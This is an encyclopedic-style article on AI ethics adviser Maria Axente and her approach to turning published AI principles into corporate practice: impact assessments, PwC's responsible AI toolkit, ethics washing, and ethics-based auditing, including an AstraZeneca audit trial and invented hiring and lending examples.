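# Maria Axente on moving AI ethics from principles to industry practice

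## Who Maria Axente is and why published principles were not enough

Maria Luciana Axente is an adviser on AI ethics and policy. She spent about ten years at the UK arm of PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, and now runs her own advisory firm, Responsible Intelligence. She focuses on the gap between what organisations publish about AI ethics and what they do when they build, buy or run AI systems. From about 2018, many companies and governments published AI principles, which were short lists of values they promised to respect, such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Axente thinks such a list changes little until a company makes people responsible for it, sets up procedures and checks, and builds a culture that supports them.

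### Career

Axente came to AI ethics from management. In *Responsible AI by design with Maria Axente, PwC UK*, a late 2021 interview on the Data Democratization Podcast, she recalls studying computer science early on in Romania, then deciding against a technical career and running businesses instead. The country was just out of communism and short of specialists, so an owner might put someone young with little experience in charge of a company. She came to Britain for an MBA and went into consulting on digital transformation. She joined PwC in 2014, according to *Maria Luciana Axente*, her speaker bureau profile on the Champions Speakers site.

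Axente worked at PwC's AI Centre of Excellence from its start, apparently in 2016, since she says in the interview that it was set up five years earlier. The team had to find out what clients would need to think about besides the engineering. She says the question of how to do AI responsibly came up gradually, and she made it her specialty. She became the firm's Responsible AI lead (in 2017, according to the bureau) and helped build its Responsible AI toolkit, a set of tools and procedures for clients. In 2023 she became Head of AI Public Policy and Ethics, a job that PwC describes as bringing ethical and policy considerations into the firm's AI strategies and leading its part in public policy debates.

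Axente did some of her policy work through the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, one of the informal cross-party groups run by MPs and peers. The group holds evidence sessions on AI, and an advisory board helps steer its programme (APPG AI, 2024). Axente sat on that board for four years from 2019, according to Champions Speakers. Her research profile at Jesus College, Cambridge, *Maria Luciana Axente*, still lists the seat, but it also still lists her at PwC. Neither the group's list of advisers from October 2024 nor the one that APPG AI (2025) published the following May includes her. PwC was one of seven organisations that paid for the group's secretariat in 2017, two years before Axente joined, according to the funding record in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*.

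Axente chaired the data analytics and AI committee at techUK, the technology industry's trade association, from April 2022, according to techUK's *First meeting of new Data Analytics & AI Committee* (2022). The speaker bureau gives 2020, but that year techUK listed her as an ordinary member and someone from Vodafone as chair.

Axente probably left PwC between late 2024 and a 2025 conference at which she was a keynote speaker. A techUK committee list that WiredGov (2024) carried in October 2024 still places her at the firm, but such lists can be out of date, so she may have left earlier. A later version from techUK (2024) includes a PwC partner but not Axente. UK Open Multimodal AI Network's *Maria Luciana Axente*, a biography for the conference keynote, describes her as founder and chief executive of Responsible Intelligence and former policy head at PwC.

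### AI ethics and responsible AI

People use the terms "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" in different ways, and Axente distinguishes between them. She uses AI ethics to mean the field of knowledge that deals with "creating a vision of a good life with AI", in which the technology is used so that people flourish and the planet is safe. Philosophers, sociologists and anthropologists do much of this work. When the podcast's host, Alexandra Ebert, suggested that ethics was the abstract half, Axente preferred to call it "more exploratory, more visionary". Responsible AI is the practice of acting on the parts of that vision that have become clear. It covers governance, risk management and design throughout a system's life. It also covers changes in habits and internal power, because new rules don't last without them.

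Axente's reason for separating ethics from responsible AI was practical. She says it let the team put the big moral debates almost to one side and work on the cases in front of them. PwC had already done something similar with the word "AI". It decided which technologies it would count as AI, so that it knew whom to hire and what to build, and left the conceptual argument alone. Many clients had no such definition and couldn't tell where analytics stopped and AI began, so they didn't know who was doing what.

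A company can put aside questions of ethical vision only as far as it has settled them before the practical work starts, and often it hasn't. In a 2024 talk reported in ERP Today's *Engineering Trust in the Heart of AI*, Axente described Microsoft engineers who had to choose a definition of fairness for an AI system and hesitated, asking "Who are we to decide?" Their hesitation makes sense, because they faced an ethical choice in the middle of an engineering task. A lending model, for example, can approve two groups of applicants at the same rate, or it can make errors about them at the same rate, but if the groups differ in how often they repay, a designer generally can't have both. Axente says the organisation should set the ethical boundaries, because engineers can bring in their own biases without meaning to. This seems right, but it means the visionary work is never quite finished, and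 the company needs people with the standing to keep doing it.

Axente also wants computer science to change its guiding question from "Can we build it" to "Should we build it". She argues that the discipline has long taught people to ask the first question, and that this attitude produced Silicon Valley and a great deal of technology whose makers gave little thought to its effects. Her main example is social media. She says engineers at the big platforms probably did consider ethics, but only at the end, because computer science schools had taught it as an afterthought. She wants universities to teach ethics throughout the main subjects, not as an optional module.

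Companies have no obvious place for that question. Axente grants that businesses see "pause and reflect" as contrary to how competitive markets operate. She also doesn't want to put the burden on individual data scientists. When Ebert reminded her of an earlier comparison between data scientists and doctors, Axente added that doctors work within a system that supports them and their patients, and that data scientists need one too. She also points out that a lot of AI enters organisations through procurement. Those organisations decide whether to buy a recruitment tool or a chatbot, not whether to build one, and Axente thinks most are "absolutely unprepared" to scrutinise what they buy.

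AI adoption was meanwhile growing fast. According to the minutes in APPG on Cyber Security (2021), Axente told the parliamentary group that 5% of respondents to a PwC survey were not using AI, down from 43% in 2019. The respondents were executives working in AI, so the figure is a poor guide to business in general.

### What a list leaves open

Fairness, transparency, privacy and autonomy appear in some form in almost every AI ethics framework, according to Computer Weekly's retrospective feature *AI experts question tech industry’s ethical commitments*. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the magazine that nobody is going to come out in favour of unfair or privacy-invasive machines, so everyone signs up to the word "fairness" while meaning very different things by it. Emmanuel Goffi, co-founder of the Global AI Ethics Institute,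 doubts that there is even that much agreement. He says a handful of Western stakeholders drew up the values and then called them universal.

Principles can also conflict with each other. Wachter lists transparency and privacy, fairness and profitability, and explainability and accuracy as conflicting pairs, and doubts that a company can honour them all in any real situation. Suppose a bank has promised both explainability and accuracy, but its staff can't explain its most accurate credit model's decisions to a refused applicant. The bank has to give up some of one to keep the other, and a plain list of values doesn't show which should take priority.

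Published principles also don't name the people responsible for applying them. A promise of transparency doesn't settle whether a product manager should delay a launch, or whether anyone in compliance may order the delay. Axente told her 2024 audience that many organisations lack visibility into the AI systems they deploy, and a company that can't list its systems can hardly put someone in charge of applying principles to them. In ICAEW's *What are the main ethical challenges of implementing AI?* (2024), an article from the accountants' professional body, she cites the Samsung employees who pasted proprietary code into ChatGPT while looking for a bug fix. A general commitment to confidentiality would probably not have stopped them. Axente advises companies to set policies on permitted uses, and on what happens to the data, before giving staff access to generative AI.

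Academic critics have been blunter than Axente. Computer Weekly quotes Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who wrote in 2019 that principles "provide few specific recommendations", and Luke Munn of the University of Queensland, who in 2022 called them meaningless, isolated and toothless. "Toothless" may be a little too strong, because people who are willing to hold a company to its principles can use the published list as a standard. In the same feature, Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, says Google's principles did not stop the company from taking a controversial contract with the Israeli government, but that unions and others could use the text as an organising tool. Wachter admires the Google workers who protested, but considers it a failure of policy that they were needed.

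Fewer companies are now taking even the first step of publishing AI principles. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that, of 200 major companies assessed, 19 published principles for the first time in 2024 and nine did so in 2025, bringing the total to 77, or 38%. The drop isn't explained by there being fewer companies left to publish. If the 200 were the same throughout and none withdrew its principles, about 151 had none at the start of 2024 and about 132 at the start of 2025, so the share of those companies that published fell from roughly 13% to 7%. The companies still without principles, which include Oracle, TSMC, Spotify and Uber, may be the most reluctant.

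Only 24 of the 200 companies explained their internal AI governance, a count that is more telling for Axente's argument. At least 53 companies have therefore published principles without explaining the governance behind them. None showed that it had carried out a comprehensive human rights impact assessment, a study of whose rights its AI systems affect and how. The Alliance counted only what companies disclosed, and some surely have arrangements they don't describe, but an outsider can't tell those companies from those that have none.

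### Ethics washing

Critics call the worst version of this ethics washing, which means displaying a commitment to ethics that does not change what an organisation does. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, likens it to greenwashing and defines it as feigning ethical concern for the sake of reputation. Two of its fellows, Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, worry that in AI a "superficially reassuring but illusory sense" that someone is handling the ethical issues becomes a reason to press ahead. Ben Wagner, then a researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, told the Associated Press in *Real or artificial?* that companies were "using ethics as a tool to reach an end, like avoiding regulation", and called the practice self-regulation under another name.

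Wagner was talking about Google. In late March 2019 the company announced a council of eight outside advisers on its use of AI. One quit within days. More than 2,400 employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, saying her views clashed with the company's professed values. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after forming it, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

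The episode is weaker evidence of ethics washing than it looks. The council collapsed over its membership, apparently before it had advised on anything, so nobody found out whether Google would have listened to it. The episode better supports a narrower point Wagner also made, that ethics takes more than a board "without an institutional framework to provide for accountability". Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought corporate efforts in general were a positive step but still had to be proven in implementation.

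Motive is hard to see from outside. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade look at power instead and argue that an ethics office with some power is not merely symbolic.

In the 2021 interview, Axente describes the gap between what companies say and what they do, though she doesn't use the phrase "ethics washing" and is gentler with companies, many of which were potential PwC clients. She says firms that want to attract scarce talent should be "doing the right thing and not just saying it", because people can see past a PR statement. By 2024 she was describing this as a difference between trust and trustworthiness. Trust is a belief about a company, shaped by perception, while trustworthiness consists of qualities an outsider can check, such as consistency and accountability. Axente wants companies to demonstrate those qualities first. A well-written set of principles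 might win some trust without making a company more trustworthy.

Unlike the harsher critics, Axente thinks the gap hurts companies, or soon will, because computer science graduates turn down big salaries in search of purpose, customers will come to care, and regulation is on its way. Gemma Galdon-Clavell, who directs the algorithmic auditing firm Eticas, told Computer Weekly that "you don't pay a price for being a bad player", and Hanna said bad publicity doesn't typically affect a company's share price. Axente's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and she concedes that the business case for ethics has always been hard to quantify. The World Benchmarking Alliance's figures fit the critics' view better. Only 24 of 200 large companies have said anything publicly about governance, and more probably would have by now if silence hurt them financially.

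## Turning principles into working rules

Axente's 2021 method for writing an ethical AI code has three steps. A company starts with its stated values. It then picks the AI principles that matter in its business and ties them to human rights. Finally, it negotiates with the people its systems will affect over what those principles mean. A small team can do most of the first two steps at a desk. The third step is slow, but the first two achieve little without it.

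### Values, principles and negotiation

Staff are more likely to take a new AI code seriously if it fits the rules they already follow, because it competes for their attention with every other rule in the company. In *9 ethical AI principles for organizations to follow*, a World Economic Forum article, Ilana Golbin, a colleague of Axente's at PwC in the US, and Axente (2021) want companies to align AI principles with their existing business ethics and objectives. Axente said on the Data Democratization Podcast that a firm with an ethics committee should prepare it to judge AI applications before considering a new one. Many of her clients found responsible AI too big a jump and began by extending their data protection work into data ethics. She encouraged this because much of the method carries over.

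For the second step, PwC had already done some sorting. Its team went through more than 90 sets of AI principles, containing over 200 principles in all, and merged them into nine. PwC's *責任あるAI* ("Responsible AI"), the Japanese edition of a 2021 report by the firm, defines them roughly as follows:

- Interpretability: the company can explain how the system decides in general, and why it made a particular prediction.
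- Reliability, robustness and security: the system works dependably over time, with suitable models and data.
- Safety: it doesn't endanger anyone's body or mental integrity.
- Human agency: the graver the ethical risk, the more people take part in the system's decisions.
- Fairness: it doesn't discriminate, and its developers don't use data sets with discriminatory bias.
- Data privacy: people control the data that trains and runs the system, including its reuse.
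- Lawfulness: everyone involved obeys the law and the relevant regulations.
- Beneficial AI: developers promote common goods such as sustainability and openness.
- Accountability: an identifiable person or company answers for the system's use and misuse.

The first two are "epistemic" principles, which a company has to satisfy before it can know whether a system meets the other seven. Golbin and Axente's article has the same two groups and the same total. Two months later, Axente and Golbin (2021) listed ten principles in *Ethical AI*, apparently from the same exercise, because they counted security separately. The Japanese edition gives the starting number as more than 100, not 200. These differences hardly affect how a company would use the list, but the number nine is clearly an editorial choice.

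A company doesn't need to give all nine principles equal weight. Golbin and Axente found fairness in every sector's principles, while safety was more common in industries with physical assets. Whichever principles a company picks, Golbin and Axente want it to be able to trace every ethically significant decision back to a recognised human right and a declared company value, so that a reviewer could see the reason for it years later. This doesn't settle conflicts between two recognised rights, such as non-discrimination and privacy. To check whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group, an employer needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which some applicants would rather keep private.

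People have to settle such conflicts in the third step, which the two articles call contextualising. The company identifies everyone with a stake in the system, finds out what they value and looks for tensions between them. It also has to take account of local law and of social norms that go beyond the law. Golbin and Axente use hiring as their example. Under the US regulator's "four-fifths rule", it is a warning sign if employers select one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The UK's Equality Act forbids direct and indirect discrimination but sets no such threshold, so an employer in both countries can't simply adopt either country's standard as its single fairness rule.

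The third step matters most because it is where people decide who should get fair treatment, in which decision, and by what measure, a choice the Microsoft engineers hesitated to make. Without that choice, according to PwC's report, several teams can each adopt their own definition of fairness and their own bias test, and all believe they have met the principle while their systems contradict one another. Negotiation also brings out objections while the system is still easy to change.

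But the company still chooses whom to invite. Job applicants have the most to lose from a bad hiring tool, and they rarely have anyone to represent them. ERP Today reported that in her 2024 talk, Axente pointed to citizen juries, in which members of the public discuss uses of AI in areas such as recruitment and medical diagnosis. Such a jury could speak for applicants, but the company could ignore it.

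### The toolkit

PwC built its toolkit to help clients do this work. PwC's 2019 *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* told companies to turn principles into specific guidelines for front-line staff. By late 2021 the toolkit had close to 30 parts, which Axente compared to Lego bricks because a client could start with whatever problem worried it most and add parts later.

Some parts are software tests for fairness, explainability, robustness, security and privacy. One checks a model's outputs against several definitions of bias, so that users can weigh a reduction in bias against any loss in performance. The other parts are advisory and help clients define roles, adapt ethical principles, classify risks and follow regulation in different countries. Axente told the podcast that the software had been less successful because most clients' procedures weren't yet settled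 enough to test. Her explanation suits a firm that sells advice, but she was also admitting that part of its product hadn't caught on.

PwC's 2021 report shows where a principle is supposed to become a rule. It divides the development of an AI system into nine stages with five decision points, at which developers and business staff need approval from managers or quality reviewers:

1. Should development go ahead?
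2. Does the model meet expectations?
3. Should the company release it?
4. Is it ready for routine operation?
5. Should the company keep it as it is, retrain it, redesign it or retire it?

Staff make ethical checks along the way. They translate principles into standards, and standards into requirements for design and governance. For example, "be fair" might become a limit on the gap between groups, and then a test that a model has to pass before the third decision.

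As client work exposed gaps, PwC made additions that included tools for managing risk and a framework for procurement. It added the framework because the team realised that clients bought most of their AI applications from suppliers. Axente distinguishes between buying a new product and having a supplier add AI features to software the client already uses. The second is easier to miss, since there may be no purchase to prompt a review. An up-to-date inventory would help. PwC's *Responsible AI* describes a current offer that includes one, along with a procedure for sorting new uses by risk. Sorting matters because a committee that has to review every system becomes a bottleneck, as PwC (2025) warned in a report on its US survey.

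### Impact assessments and early ethics work

Axente advises companies that have principles, and perhaps an ethics board, to make impact assessments their first practical step. An impact assessment is a set of questions, asked before and during a project, about who a system will affect and how. She finds ethical frameworks "fuzzy" by comparison, and says they are often designed with one organisation in mind, which makes them hard for others to use. The format is also familiar, since the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already requires assessments for some uses of personal data. Companies can also learn from environmental and human rights assessments.

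According to Axente, technical teams accepted that the ethical work was necessary and had asked for a list of questions, with help turning the answers into requirements. She also expects that answering the questions will get people used to asking whom a decision might hurt. She bases this on what she has observed in client work, without a before-and-after comparison.

Axente's second reason for starting early is that a company that deals with ethics during design will have less risk to manage later, because she says the vast majority of AI risks are ethical. Her list of ethical risks includes bias and opacity, but also instability and hacking. If reliability, security and obeying the law all count as ethical principles, as they do on PwC's list, then almost anything that can go wrong with a system is an ethical risk by definition. The useful part of her claim is that early ethical work needs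 little investment, in her view, whereas compliance and round-the-clock monitoring will be expensive. She doesn't estimate how much a company would save. She also doesn't suggest that early work can replace compliance and monitoring, because AI systems are probabilistic and a company has to keep watching them after release.

### An invented example: buying a CV-screening tool

In an invented example, a British hotel chain gets 12,000 applications a year for 400 jobs. It wants to buy a tool that scores CVs so its recruiters read only the top quarter. Before the chain asks for bids, a group from HR, legal and recruitment works through an impact assessment with some recently hired staff.

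They begin by asking whether the chain needs the tool at all. They find that a third of applicants can't work the shifts on offer, which one extra question on the application form would reveal. The chain adds the question but still wants help with the other 8,000 CVs, so the group continues.

| Question | Answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Whom could the tool harm? | Applicants with career breaks, foreign qualifications or disabilities | The tender defines fair treatment of these groups, in terms the chain has negotiated with staff and recent applicants |
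| What did the tool learn from? | Past hiring decisions, mostly by American retailers | The vendor documents its training data and lets the chain test the tool on old applications before signing |
| Does it pass men and women at similar rates? | In a test on 1,000 CVs from each group, it passes 300 men and 200 women | The vendor stops the tool from marking down career breaks; the chain repeats the test before launch and every quarter |
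| Can rejected applicants find out why? | No, recruiters see only a score | The tool gives its main reasons; a recruiter reviews any rejection that an applicant challenges |
| What happens to the CVs? | The vendor keeps them to improve its product | The contract forbids reuse and sets a deletion date |
| Who would notice if the tool changed? | Nobody, because the vendor updates it without notice | The vendor announces updates; a named manager can suspend the tool, and the chain can end the contract if a test fails |

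In the test, women pass at 67% of the men's rate, well below the American four-fifths threshold. If the change to career breaks meant that 270 men and 230 women passed, the women's rate would be 85% of the men's and the tool would clear the threshold. In Britain the chain would still have to check whether any remaining criterion puts women at a disadvantage without a good justification, so it could use the ratio to prompt a review but not to answer that question.

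The chain can get these changes fairly easily before signing because the vendor wants the sale. After signing, it would have to renegotiate and might have to reconsider people it had already turned down. Early ethics work could plausibly save later risk work here. But a large vendor could refuse most of these terms to a small customer. The chain would then have a good reason not to buy, which helps only if someone there has the authority to refuse the deal.

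### Short cycles and generative AI

Axente calls changing an organisation a long-term journey. Since companies resist stopping to reflect, she suggests working in sprints, the short cycles that software teams use. A team uses an impact assessment to find where a change would do most good, makes the change and moves on to the next area. The hotel chain might start with recruitment and leave its pricing software for later. The approach is weakest on negotiation. A team can test a CV tool in a fortnight, but it is unlikely to agree with staff and applicants on what counts as fair in that time. Unless someone keeps that discussion going from one sprint to the next, the team will be tempted to drop it.

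Generative AI made this harder, because employees could start using a chatbot without any project for anyone to assess. In the 2024 ICAEW article, Axente advised organisations to set policies before giving staff access, and warned that they also lacked well-developed training programmes. She didn't want to restrict people too tightly, since leaders hope they will be creative. Besides the Samsung leak, she cited a complaint against OpenAI by NOYB, a privacy group. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong birthday for a public figure and, according to the complaint, OpenAI refused to correct it. Axente treats the Samsung leak as misuse and the wrong birthday as a limitation of the technology. A policy on permitted uses could prevent such misuse, but staff also need training to learn when to check an answer.

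Policies can end up "buried in a handbook", as Axente put it in a later interview with European Business Magazine. She runs workshops in which staff work through simulated dilemmas in procurement, marketing or operations. She also wants employees to feel safe questioning AI and free not to use it. Interviews by the Institute of Business Ethics and Acteon, reported in Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026), suggest that an organisation may not notice the gap between its principles and its employees' behaviour. Workshops could reveal some of that gap.

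By 2024 Axente was presenting the method as three layers that together make a system trustworthy. The technical layer consists of testing, monitoring and validation by experts who explain their decisions openly. The institutional layer adds standard procedures and clear accountability, and the stakeholder layer involves social scientists, policymakers and end users. Most of this was already in the 2021 method, but layers, unlike steps, have no end point, so engagement can continue for as long as the system runs. This is consistent with *The gaps that never were* (2025), which found that principles and practices in the organisations it covers developed together and kept changing, so the usual idea of a gap to be bridged between them didn't fit.

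### Does the method reach the real obstacles?

Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, a paper at the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics, gives reasons to doubt that questionnaires and toolkits can do enough. The paper is a synthesis of published research, with no new survey or experiment, and Ruster doesn't explain how the works were chosen. It identifies four barriers to responsible AI:

- developers regard technology as neutral;
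- employees who see a problem lack the power to act on it;
- so many people each build one part of a system that nobody feels responsible for the whole;
- the organisation's culture doesn't support the work.

Ruster then maps the barriers onto four levels at which someone can intervene in a system. From shallowest to deepest, these are its technical settings, its processes, the structures and incentives around it, and its purpose. The barriers occur at all four levels, but technical approaches, which Ruster says include impact assessments and audits, reach only the first two.

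The second barrier is the most awkward for Axente. Ruster cites a 2023 study by Widder and colleagues, in which software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist. Many kept quiet because they needed the money, feared being blacklisted or depended on the job for a visa. These engineers already had the kind of questions Axente's data scientists wanted, but couldn't do much with the answers.

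Still, Ruster's label doesn't fit everything Axente proposes. The advisory half of the toolkit deals with roles and operating models, which belong to the structural level. Ruster also reports a proposal that customers write training data and model cards (short documents describing a model's uses and limits) into their contracts, much as the hotel chain does, and places it at the structural level too. An assessment can reach that level if its answers go into a contract or can stop a purchase, rather than just being filed away. Another study in the review, by Madaio and colleagues, found that fairness checklists could formalise haphazard procedures and give individuals more confidence to act, but worked best when they fitted existing processes and the culture supported them.

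The review is less favourable to sprints. Ruster lists agile working that rushes out early versions of products as one of the pressures that work against responsibility. In one study, start-up developers had ethical concerns but set them aside because they were only building a prototype. Axente wants to use the same way of working to slow companies down at the right moments. This might work if a sprint can end in a decision not to release, but she doesn't say who would make that decision.

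There is little evidence on outcomes. Ruster quotes a 2021 review that found little sign that tools for translating principles into practice make algorithmic systems easier to govern, and thinks little has changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is somewhat more encouraging. This review of 161 empirical studies of people working in industry found meaningful progress, but also limited training, uneven support from employers and a shortage of measures that suit everyday work. A short list of questions about a real purchase could suit everyday work, but it doesn't provide the employer's support.

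## Auditing a company against its own principles

Axente's second proposal is to check whether a company follows its own rules for AI systems, because even good rules may be ignored without the company knowing. *Ethics-based auditing of automated decision-making systems* (Mökander and Axente, 2021) discusses how auditors could compare a company's conduct with its own ethical principles. Jakob Mökander, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote the first draft, and Axente validated, reviewed and edited it, so her podcast interview is a better guide to what mattered to her in the idea. In the interview, she called auditing "a bit of a reverse engineering" of the work on principles. The company already has policies, training and perhaps an ethics board, and the auditor works backwards to find what is missing and whether the parts connect. For example, the auditor might find that the board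 never hears what internal audit has found.

### Soft yet formal

An ethics-based audit is a structured check of an organisation's or system's past or present behaviour against principles set in advance. Mökander and Axente apply it to automated decision-making systems, meaning software that makes judgements about people or their environment with little or no human intervention. Their examples include loan approval and medical diagnosis.

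They call this kind of audit "soft" yet "formal". It is soft because no law requires it or enforces its findings. In a companion paper with the same main title, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) call a mechanism formal if the organisation officially states, documents and communicates it. A manager's habit of asking about bias in meetings is a soft, informal check. If the company writes the question into its procedures and records the answers, the check becomes formal but remains voluntary.

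The audit covers conduct that is legal but may still deserve scrutiny. The auditor's main tasks are to get people to think about ethics at the right moments and to make sure the company could answer a later inquiry from its records. Most people would expect something stricter from the word "audit". Axente questioned on the Data Democratization Podcast whether anyone should use the word while no legal framework requires companies to act on the findings. Her worry is fair, because a company can commission a critical report and change nothing.

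### Eleven places to look

Mökander and Axente want the audit to cover the whole organisation because software is only part of what produces a decision. People choose the software's purpose, data and targets, and other people act on its outputs. Mökander and colleagues warn against looking for a single broken part, since most serious failures come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. For example, a lender whose model works exactly as specified can still treat people badly if the specification was bad.

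The 2021 paper identifies 11 intervention points, which are decisions or activities at which someone can change a system's design or behaviour. They fall roughly into these groups:

- Direction: vision and value statements; principles and codes of conduct.
- Scrutiny: ethics boards and review committees; stakeholder consultation; channels for reporting concerns.
- Staff: education and training; performance criteria and incentives.
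- Product: development; deployment and redesign.
- Checking: periodic audits; monitoring of outputs.

The code of conduct comes first because it sets the standard for everything else. Mökander and Axente point out that an audit has to demonstrate that the company follows its code, so publishing one doesn't count as an audit. The auditor therefore needs a code specific enough that someone could break it. An auditor can test a fairness rule that names the groups, the measure and the person responsible, but "We value fairness" is too vague to test.

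Incentives are easy to miss in an audit because they don't appear in the software. If a company's code of ethics calls for care but its bonuses reward volume, many employees will sensibly pursue volume. An auditor who reads only the code of ethics and the model's test results would miss this conflict.

Output monitoring covers what happens between audits. A self-learning system may change after passing a test, and the test may not have resembled real use. Mökander and Axente suggest that companies start by adding ethical questions to their existing periodic audits, and also monitor outputs continuously. Someone has to decide beforehand which results should cause alarm and who will respond.

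### An invented example: a lender's approval gap

In an invented example, a lender promises to treat applicants fairly. Software scores the applications, and staff check documents and make the final decision. Their bonus depends on the average time from application to approval. The lender allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the approval rates of two groups, A and B.

In one month, 1,000 people from each group apply. The lender approves 600 (60%) from group A and 450 (45%) from group B. The 15-point gap exceeds the limit and triggers an alert to the head of lending. The rule also needs a minimum number of applications, because with only 20 applicants in each group, 12 and 9 approvals would produce the same gap, quite possibly by chance.

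The auditor asks:

- Who chose 10 points, and did anyone likely to lose from the choice take part?
- Does "fairly" mean similar approval rates, similar error rates or something else, and where did the lender write this down?
- What does it cost an employee to spend another week on a difficult application?
- Who received the alert, and could that person have suspended the software?

The question about cost uncovers a problem. Staff have been refusing applicants with missing documents instead of chasing the paperwork, because a slow approval lowers the bonus and a refusal doesn't count towards the average. Group B includes more self-employed people, whose income takes longer to verify. Staff refused 90 applicants from group B over missing documents and 20 from group A. The lender reopens those files and finds that 60 of the group B applicants and 10 of the group A applicants qualify. The approval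 rates become 51% for group B and 61% for group A, a gap of exactly 10 points.

The auditor can now report that the lender broke its own limit, that the bonus contributed and that the lender corrected the decisions. But the auditor can't determine from this whether the remaining gap is fair. It may reflect differences in income and debt, which may themselves reflect older discrimination. The audit also can't show that 10 points was the right limit. The lender could also have met it by refusing 50 more people from group A, which would have helped nobody in group B. And a limit in percentage points is lax when approvals are rare. Rates of 20% and 10% would pass, although one group would get loans half as often as the other. The lender has to settle these matters with the people its decisions affect, and the auditor can only check that it did so and recorded its reasons.

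### Shopping, bluewashing and lobbying

Ethics washing is the display of ethical commitment without any change in conduct. Mökander and colleagues take three related but more specific practices from earlier work by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who co-wrote the companion paper. Ethics shopping means mixing principles from different sources to justify what a company already does. Ethics bluewashing means making unsupported claims about a system in order to look more ethical. Ethics lobbying means using ethics to delay or avoid good and necessary legislation.

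An audit makes ethics shopping harder because the principles are set before the results are known. After seeing the 15-point gap, the lender can't quietly switch to a measure on which it does better. The audit also makes bluewashing harder, since it requires evidence for each claim and leaves a record that others can follow. This helps outsiders only if they learn the results, and Mökander and Axente treat openness about findings as best practice rather than a requirement of the audit.

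Their answer to lobbying is weaker. They say companies should not use audits as an excuse to delay necessary laws, but a trade body could easily cite its members' voluntary audits as a reason not to legislate. They also concede that auditing itself can be abused in all three ways.

A company can withhold data or code as a trade secret, which may leave an auditor unable to verify its claims. The auditor also needs to be independent. Mökander and Axente would accept a government body, a contractor, an industry association or a department inside the company, provided it operates outside the normal chain of command. This condition addresses the risk that a manager will suppress a finding, but it does less about a contractor's incentive to please a client who might hire it again.

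An auditor can expose a conflict between values such as accuracy and equal treatment but, even with better access, can't say which should take priority. Mökander and Axente hope for resolutions that are publicly defensible, even if imperfect.

A voluntary audit also can't do much about a company that doesn't want to comply. Such a company can choose easy principles, offer the auditor its best projects and keep the report to itself, or it can refuse an audit. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that good results depend on justifiable values and "sincere intentions". Voluntary auditing will probably attract companies that already mean well, though it may still help them.

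### A trial at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees, published principles for ethical data and AI in November 2020 and was audited against them a year later. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. An outside firm reviewed the company's general governance arrangements, then looked closely at selected projects. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. It included no technical tests of any AI system.

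The first difficulty was deciding what counted as AI. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared extra paperwork for methods they had used for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," one manager protested, describing the work as large-scale analytics. AstraZeneca settled for a list of examples. The rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis.

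This was a sensible compromise, but it left the company without a full inventory of its systems, so the auditors relied on the business to identify projects for close review. A less willing company could easily hide a bad project, though Mökander and Floridi don't suggest that anyone did so here.

Systems bought from suppliers were also hard to audit. The auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned their training data, but neither they nor AstraZeneca could fully see how suppliers had trained their systems. One employee had tried to get a partner's data and failed. Mökander and Floridi conclude that audits must cover procurement and hold bought systems to the same standard as the company's own, because otherwise teams may outsource their riskier projects.

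AstraZeneca's business areas also operated independently and had different ideas of risk. Researchers working with patient data thought of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. The company had taken over six months to write the principles and another year to spread them. Even during the audit, people in some parts of the company didn't know about the document that explained how to apply them.

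Because the auditors were coming, managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas set up procedures so they would have something to show. One interviewee worried that preparation was taking up too much attention. Another, surprised by the focus on assumptions and paperwork, said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The auditors learned most from open questions and follow-ups, which Mökander and Floridi prefer to a yes-or-no checklist that staff can tick without thinking.

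This evidence supports the claim that a large company can carry out such an audit and learn about its own management from it. It doesn't show that the audit made any AI system fairer or safer, because Mökander and Floridi didn't try to measure that. They add that an audit of processes alone can't verify what a self-learning system will do over time. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, which he and Floridi disclose in the study. The findings are hardly flattering to the company, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

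### Unready clients and interested sellers

In 2021 Axente thought most companies were "not there yet" on auditing because procedures were still unsettled, a problem that had also held back PwC's software tests. An auditor can't assess a procedure until it is clear who is supposed to do what. Her view is in some tension with a paper from the same autumn that recommends audits to companies.

AstraZeneca's experience suggests a partial answer. Its arrangements were unfinished too, and the approaching audit pushed people to work on them. But it had adopted principles, and about four full-time staff were coordinating the effort. A company without principles or coordinating staff would do better to begin with an inventory and a few impact assessments, and to use its first outside review to find gaps. Such a review wouldn't verify much, so the company shouldn't advertise it as verification.

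Firms that sell assurance, which means checking and reporting whether claims about a system are true, have less reason to tell a client to wait. Mökander and Axente name PwC, EY, KPMG and Deloitte as developing such services. The paper's declaration of interests states that Axente works for a professional services company that helps clients manage technology-related risks. It doesn't name PwC, and the title page lists her under the parliamentary group on AI, so readers have to infer that her employer stood to gain from wider auditing. The paper also discloses that a Google-funded fellowship supported Mökander's research.

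This makes independence more pressing, though it doesn't refute the argument. PwC's toolkit helped clients write principles and design procedures, and a firm that then audited the same client would partly be assessing its own work.

### What governments could do

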